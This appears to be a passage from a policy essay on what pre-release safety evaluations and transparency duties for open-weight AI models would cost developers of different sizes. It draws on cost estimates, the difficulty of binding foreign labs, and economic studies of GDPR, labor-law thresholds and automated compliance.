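Testing how well a model hacks is cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at the company network, using up to 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts, plus five tries at each of AISI's 70 short tasks, would cost at most about $900 for GLM-5.2 and $25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, assuming the same price per token across all tasks.

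The tests themselves are harder to get. Experts built AISI's simulated networks, and a small developer couldn't build anything similar for $900. It could instead use public tests such as ExploitBench, a set of browser flaws that Carnegie Mellon University developed and that UK AISI and CAISI used to test K3. Biology is harder to test because the best questions are private.

With suitable public tests, a law could adopt the staged testing that Mougan and colleagues suggest. Every developer above some low compute limit would have its models screened, and only models that scored above a set mark would need a full evaluation. The expected cost for one model is then s + pE, where s is the cost of screening, p is the chance that the model scores above the mark, and E is the cost of the full evaluation. Suppose screening costs $10,000, mostly in staff time, and the full evaluation costs $1 million.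 A university whose model has a 1% chance of scoring above the mark would expect to pay $20,000, while a startup near the frontier with an 80% chance would expect to pay $810,000.

If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the larger Apertus model would need screening, which would cost less than 0.2% of the $6 million to $9 million spent on training it. EleutherAI's filtered models would be exempt. The lab that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning would also be exempt if the law counted only the compute the lab itself used, but then a lab could fine-tune K3 for hacking at little cost and publish the result without screening. The best protection would be to include such fine-tuning in K3's own evaluation, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, so that the company that trained the model pays for it.

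A quick screening test with no special effort understates what a determined attacker could get from a model, so the screening threshold would have to be well below the level that worries regulators. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, which would cost $1 million each and be hardest on small developers.

Screening doesn't help a small developer whose model really is dangerous. But so far, the developers of the strongest open-weight models have not been poor. On the assumptions used earlier for gpt-oss, a full evaluation of K3 would cost about $2.1 million ($800,000 in fixed costs and $1.3 million for computing). That is 8% of the estimated cost of the training run but only about 0.1% of what Moonshot raised in May. A rule based on funding or spending would treat Moonshot as well-off, which it is, while one based on last year's revenue treats it as a small business. Anthropic's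 proposal counts research spending, and Moonshot could well exceed the proposal's threshold of $1 billion a year.

Moonshot's scarcer resource is chips. The estimate includes about 660,000 chip-hours of computing. Moonshot is already turning away paying customers, so it would have to take those hours from its service or from its next model. Google would face the same choice, but it has many more chips.

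The poor developer with a dangerous model may still arrive, because training costs fall while the fixed part of an evaluation stays put. If training a model as good as K3 became 2.5 times cheaper every year, the evaluation would weigh more each time:

| Years after K3 | Cost of training a model as good as K3 | Cost of the evaluation | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $26 million | $2.1 million | 8% |
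| 1 | $10.6 million | $1.3 million | 13% |
| 2 | $4.2 million | $1.0 million | 24% |
| 3 | $1.7 million | $0.9 million | 52% |

By the third year, a university could afford the training run but would struggle to pay for the evaluation. The evaluation might be unnecessary by then, since much stronger models would probably be available to download and a weaker new model would add little risk. A screening threshold that rises with the best available open-weight model would spare the university the evaluation. But it would also let total risk rise a little with each release, which is the danger Wallace and colleagues pointed out.

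### Duties that stop at the border

K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all come from Chinese companies, over which American and European regulators have limited power. The Trinity College Dublin group, for example, could find no training-data summary from Moonshot. Publishing one is fairly easy, and if Moonshot ignores that duty, the EU can't count on it to carry out an expensive one.

The AI Office could fine Moonshot up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request for information or an evaluation. On revenue of $300 million, 3% is $9 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. Collecting it from a company in Beijing might be difficult. Moonshot has also moved its legal home from offshore to mainland China to qualify for its stock-market listing, according to China Money Network.

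Chinese companies do answer to their own government. Kitson writes that Chinese agencies had reportedly opened data-security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could delay Moonshot's listing. But those investigations concern how the companies handle data, and a company could pass one without testing whether its model helps hackers.

Suppose a testing duty applies to Thinking Machines but not to Moonshot, and each trains a model at K3's estimated cost. Testing raises Thinking Machines' costs by about 8%, and the company has to wait for the results while Moonshot publishes. Meta would have the same duty, but it earns its money from advertising and could survive losing the open-weight market to Chinese competitors, while a startup whose whole business depends on its open models could not. So a duty that only Western companies obey gives Chinese developers an advantage over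 American and European ones, and it harms small Western developers the most.

A testing rule would also improve safety less than it appears to. If it kept an American model weaker than K3 off the internet, attackers would use K3 instead. The rule would reduce the danger only when the model it blocked was more capable than anything already available to download. To address this, Amodei wants similar testing worldwide, which would require China's agreement.

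Western governments have some influence over Chinese models even without that agreement. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights came out, though no law required Moonshot to let them. Governments could also regulate the companies that host the models. An American or European law could require a safety evaluation before Microsoft, Amazon or Google sells access to K3, and Microsoft can afford one more easily than a startup can. That would put Moonshot's hosted model under the same rule as its Western competitors' and give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate. It would not stop an attacker from renting three servers and running a private copy.

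## What privacy, securities and labor rules did to small and large firms

Nobody has yet measured how release duties affect competition among AI developers, because the duties are too new. California's have applied since January 2026, and the EU has been able to enforce its own only since August. But economists have studied older privacy and employment rules for years. Some of those rules applied to nearly everyone and others exempted small firms, so the studies help test both the critics' argument about fixed costs and the defenders' argument about exemptions.

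### Privacy rules and the biggest vendors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect, use and share personal data. It took effect on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied its effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media tools.

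Researchers followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, using software that visited each site as a French user would and recorded which vendors the site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to about 12.5. Sites were more likely to keep big vendors than small ones.

The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and 100 equal firms score 100. For all vendors together, the index rose about 17% that week, from 146 to 171.

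| Market | Change in concentration after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks | Leading vendor | How often sites kept the leader when they dropped one of two vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% | | |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% | Google | 98.9% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% | Google | 74.3% |
| Visitor statistics | +5.8% | −0.2% | Google | 93.5% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% | Facebook | 87.2% |

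Google and Facebook account for the whole rise in concentration. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6%, so mid-sized vendors did not take market share from small ones.

This looks like strong support for the critics, although they usually blame the cost of compliance, which wasn't necessarily the problem here. Customers dropped the small vendors, perhaps because Google had a better product or seemed less likely to get a website into legal trouble.

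A company that builds on an open-weight model could make the same choice. If its lawyers worry about where a model came from, they may prefer one from Google to one from a university, even if the university has met every legal obligation. Exempting small developers wouldn't prevent this and might make it worse. The EU excuses small open-source providers from writing documentation for companies that build on their models, but a cautious company may want the documentation anyway.

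The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though advertising remained more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues treat the later figures cautiously because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group. European regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned they could go back to their old vendors. Data from the first few months of the AI Act could mislead in the same way.

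### Did the GDPR kill a third of all apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%. The paper attributes both changes to the law.

The claim that the GDPR made apps disappear is doubtful. According to a reply from the University of Oxford (2022), Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that didn't meet newer technical standards. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

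Google's cleanup could explain some of the study's evidence at least as well as the GDPR could. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere. The apps that disappeared had also received fewer updates. Janßen and colleagues suggest that the developers of these apps had decided not to pay for compliance, but Google was removing apps that had not been updated.

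The evidence about new apps is better, because their number also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's cleanup can't explain. The decline began before May 2018 on both stores, perhaps because developers anticipated the law, although something else could have affected both stores.

The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are the most direct evidence that the GDPR drove out some products. They probably understate the effect, because they come from developers who were still in business.

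The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of usage, but the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers apparently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the costs discouraged future hits as well as obscure projects. If small labs are equally bad at predicting which of their models will matter, a duty that stops a few hundred minor releases could also stop some important ones.

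### Why mid-sized firms spend the most

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, looked at all American regulation together. They classified 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation. They then used government survey data on about 1.2 million workplaces, from 2002 to 2014, to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill paid for regulatory work. On their narrowest definition, the average was 1.34%. (The Future Society's highest estimate for the AI Act is also 1.34%, but of the investment in a model, so the match is a coincidence.)

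The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with their size until about 500 employees, then falls. Firms of that size spend a 47% larger share than the smallest firms and an 18% larger share than the largest.

Exemptions seem to explain the rise. Trebbi and colleagues found that the rules themselves, as distinct from inspections, accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest and mid-sized firms. The fall seems to come from fixed costs. Large firms can afford compliance specialists, who handle the work more efficiently, and their share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

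For AI, the shape of the curve matters more than the number 500. The most exposed would be mid-sized developers just large enough for a law to cover, such as Moonshot or Thinking Machines. A university would be exempt, and Google could spread the cost over many models.

The study probably understates the burden on newcomers. It leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which is most of what a lab would pay for its first release. It also covers only existing firms, so it misses businesses that never opened because of regulation.

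Small firms have done worse under some individual rules. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Hopkins in which the smallest firms' paperwork and tax compliance costs, relative to sales, were about twice those of the largest. They also cite a 1990 study by Thomas, which found that US drug regulation had large negative effects on small pharmaceutical companies. Drug approval resembles a pre-release obligation more closely than most rules do, because a company has to test its product before selling it.

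### Staying just below a threshold

Many French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and some firms stay at 49 to avoid them. Economists call this bunching, when there are more firms than expected just below a limit and fewer just above it.

Bunching below a size threshold can be used to estimate how much a rule costs firms. Suppose a firm would earn the most with 53 employees if the rules were the same for everyone. If it stops at 49, avoiding the rules must save it more than the profit it would make from four more workers. The estimated cost rises with the number of firms that hold back and the amount of growth they give up. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen's *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, which uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, estimates that the rules' cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor.

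In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues found that small firms gained the most from these laws, while workers lost the most, followed by large firms. One plausible reason is that when larger firms hire less, wages fall and exempt firms can hire more cheaply. A costly rule can therefore benefit the small firms it exempts. The same version estimated the loss to the economy at less than 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely, but more than 5% if wages could not fall.

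American securities law has similar limits. In 2010, for example, Congress exempted public companies from having an outside auditor check their financial controls if their publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. A company near that limit has a reason to sell fewer shares, though it can't control its share price as precisely as a French firm can control its headcount.

AI developers would probably be more likely to stay just below a compute threshold than a revenue threshold. Suppose California's duties for large developers cost $5 million a year, and half of every extra dollar of revenue is profit. A company would then give up at most $10 million in revenue to avoid the duties, so only a company that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $510 million would have a reason to keep its revenue below $500 million. Successful AI companies pass through that range quickly,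 as Z.AI's growth in 2026 shows. At most, such a company might delay a contract from December to January.

Staying below a compute threshold is much easier, because a developer chooses how much data to train on. For example, Inkling would have been just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if Thinking Machines had trained it on 40 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. At the chip prices used above, this would have saved the company about $1.6 million but made the model slightly weaker. Thinking Machines didn't do this, and it ran extensive safety tests anyway, so one of the few models known to be close to the threshold doesn't fit the theory that developers bunch just below it. But Inkling came out in July 2026, before the EU could enforce its rules.

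If bunching begins, a chart of new models by training compute would show a cluster between about 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and a gap just above. This might take years to see, because only a small number of models come near the threshold each year and many developers don't publish their token counts. Garicano and colleagues, by contrast, had data on every firm in France. Some developers might also stay under the limit by changing what they count as training or by distilling a stronger model, which would leave a less clear pattern.

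Bunching would do little direct harm to small developers, because most are far below any threshold. It would matter more to labs that fine-tune other developers' models, because the best open model available to them might be slightly weaker as a result.

### What compliance cost one AI startup

The highest figures from an actual AI company concern self-driving vehicles. PerceptIn, a California startup founded in 2016, spent an average of $344,000 on compliance for each deployment, against about $150,000 on research and development. That is 2.3 times as much, according to Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, whose authors draw on first-hand experience with the company. They describe three projects:

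- In China, no testing standard existed, so PerceptIn wrote its own plan and spent $300,000 a year simulating traffic situations. It had budgeted nothing for this.
- A European city asked for a plan to deal with 40 risky scenarios. PerceptIn expected this to take 20 days of one person's work and cost $10,000, but it took 400 days of work and $200,000.
- In Japan, the company spent $500,000 and more than two years on preparation, promotion and marketing to win the confidence of officials.

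These three projects average $333,000, so the overall figure may be based on few other projects. Counting marketing as compliance is also debatable. PerceptIn needed permission in each city to drive vehicles among pedestrians, while a developer that publishes weights does so once for the whole world.

The article also simulates a tripling of fixed compliance costs. The startup's operating margin drops from 13% to −7%, while a tech giant's barely changes. The 20-point drop implies that the startup's original fixed cost was 10% of its revenue. That 10% is an assumption, so the simulation illustrates how fixed costs work but isn't evidence of how large they are.

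The European case is the most useful for AI law because it shows the effect vague requirements can have. Compliance took PerceptIn 20 times as long as planned, and its engineers had to stop developing the product to work on it. A law that tells developers to take "reasonable care" could cause similar overruns, unlike a list of seven items for a model card. The article suggests that specialist firms could handle compliance for many startups and spread the fixed cost among them.

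### A game between a model's maker and its user

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to model how rules would change a developer's decision to open a model. In its two-player game, a "generalist", such as Meta, builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" fine-tunes it for a particular use.

A regulator first sets an openness threshold between 0 (fully closed) and 1 (fully open), and a penalty for models less open than that. The generalist and specialist then agree on how to split revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. The penalty represents the duties that a developer avoids by qualifying for an open-source exemption like the EU's.

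The generalist keeps its model closed if the penalty p is too small:

p < θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

Here θ is the openness threshold and δ is the generalist's share of the revenue. The model's performance is α₀ before fine-tuning and α₁ after it, and revenue equals final performance. The generalist gains ε in reputation from being open and saves c in hosting costs, both per unit of performance. The right-hand side is the generalist's net loss from opening the model just enough to comply, which is the lost revenue plus the cost of documenting and releasing the model, minus the benefits of openness.

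For example, suppose the threshold is 0.2, the players split revenue equally, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. Ignoring the small gain from fine-tuning, a generalist whose model has a performance of 1 will open it if the penalty is more than about 0.27. One whose model has a performance of 5 will open it only if the penalty is more than 1.34. A fixed penalty of 0.3 would therefore lead the weaker developer to open its model, while the stronger one would pay the penalty and keep its model closed. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling penalties to performance for this reason.

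A penalty too small to change the generalist's decision leaves both players worse off and the model no more open. A penalty that makes the model more open can benefit both players if the original model is weak, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. If the original model is strong, the specialist gains at the generalist's expense. If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, the generalist releases nothing.

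A pre-release obligation on open weights would have the opposite effect, because it would make opening a model more expensive. That raises the right-hand side of the formula, so the generalist keeps its model closed in more cases and the specialist loses access. This supports the warning from critics of SB 1047 that universities would suffer if Meta stopped publishing weights.

The game has only one generalist, so it can't directly show whether Meta or a university could better afford to release a model. It also assumes that the cost of documenting and releasing a model grows in proportion to the model's performance, which leaves out the fixed costs at the center of the dispute. It doesn't include any harm from a dangerous model, so it can't show whether a duty is worthwhile.

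### Could AI make compliance cheap?

The fixed costs of compliance could shrink if AI systems did most of the work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI agents will be able to run safety tests, attack other models to find weaknesses, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Some developers already use AI for part of their adversarial testing. The saving could be large, because compliance costs are mostly labor. In American finance, labor made up 94% of compliance costs, according to a 2006 Securities Industry Association survey cited by Trebbi and colleagues.

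O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, propose that some laws take effect only once compliance is cheap. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of a model that cost more than $10 million to train and could substantially help a novice to engineer a pathogen. Testing for that ability now depends heavily on human experts, and O'Keefe and Frazier think a large firm could manage such testing but a smaller one might not. The law would take effect only when officials found an automated test that cost no more than $10,000 per model, was available to every developer on fair terms, and had false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each.

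A compute or revenue threshold protects developers below it but doesn't help a startup just above it. A cap on the price of testing would help every developer the law covers. If a model cost $10 million to train, a $1 million evaluation would add 10% to that cost, while a $10,000 test would add 0.1%.

However, with a 1% error rate, half of the flagged models could still be safe. If the test is run on 1,000 models and ten are dangerous, it would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about ten of the 990 harmless ones. A large company could pay experts to clear a wrongly flagged model, while a small one might have to give up on the release. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that the dangerous ability might arrive before the automated test does, in which case the law would take effect too late, and that someone could use the test to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

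Automation suits documentation duties best. An AI agent with access to a lab's records could draft a model card or a training-data summary in minutes. But Meta would still be reluctant to reveal its data, and labs would still have to remove data they had no right to use.

It applies only partly to adversarial evaluation. Researchers' time makes up $500,000 of the rough $1 million estimate for testing gpt-oss. If AI did nine-tenths of that work at negligible cost, the total would fall to about $550,000, most of it for specialists, outside reviewers and computing. For a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, the fixed part alone would fall from 1.8 times the cost of training to about 0.8 times, which is still far too much for most universities. Replacing the specialists would save more, but a regulator might not trust an AI system alone to judge another model's biology answers.

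Automating the paperwork helps least with tamper-resistance for now, because no known safeguard withstands a determined attacker. AI agents might help researchers find a better safeguard, but that benefit would come from the discovery, not from cheaper compliance.

Automation can't shorten a legally required wait either. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that would stop developers from distributing the weights of their most advanced models for six months. A startup with one product would have to wait the full six months however good its software was.

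### Developers who don't sell anything

The older studies are mostly about firms that sell something. An app developer facing higher costs can raise its price, show more ads or spread the expense over more customers. A developer that gives its weights away can't recover its costs this way, because extra downloads bring in no money. A nonprofit like EleutherAI has to cover them from grants or donations. The studies may therefore underestimate the burden a duty would place on nonprofits and universities.

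Even a modest duty might stop an academic release. A research group gets much of its reward from the paper, which it can publish without the weights. If releasing the weights takes an extra month of work, the group loses little by withholding them. Most of the loss falls on other researchers who would have used the model.

Academic groups also don't compete for market share, so the usual measures of competition would barely change if they left. Suppose 100 university labs together account for 1% of all downloads of open-weight models. If they all stopped publishing weights, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would rise by about 2%. A better way to measure the new laws' effect on small releasers would be to count how many groups publish weights each year, and how many publish a paper about a model but withhold the weights.
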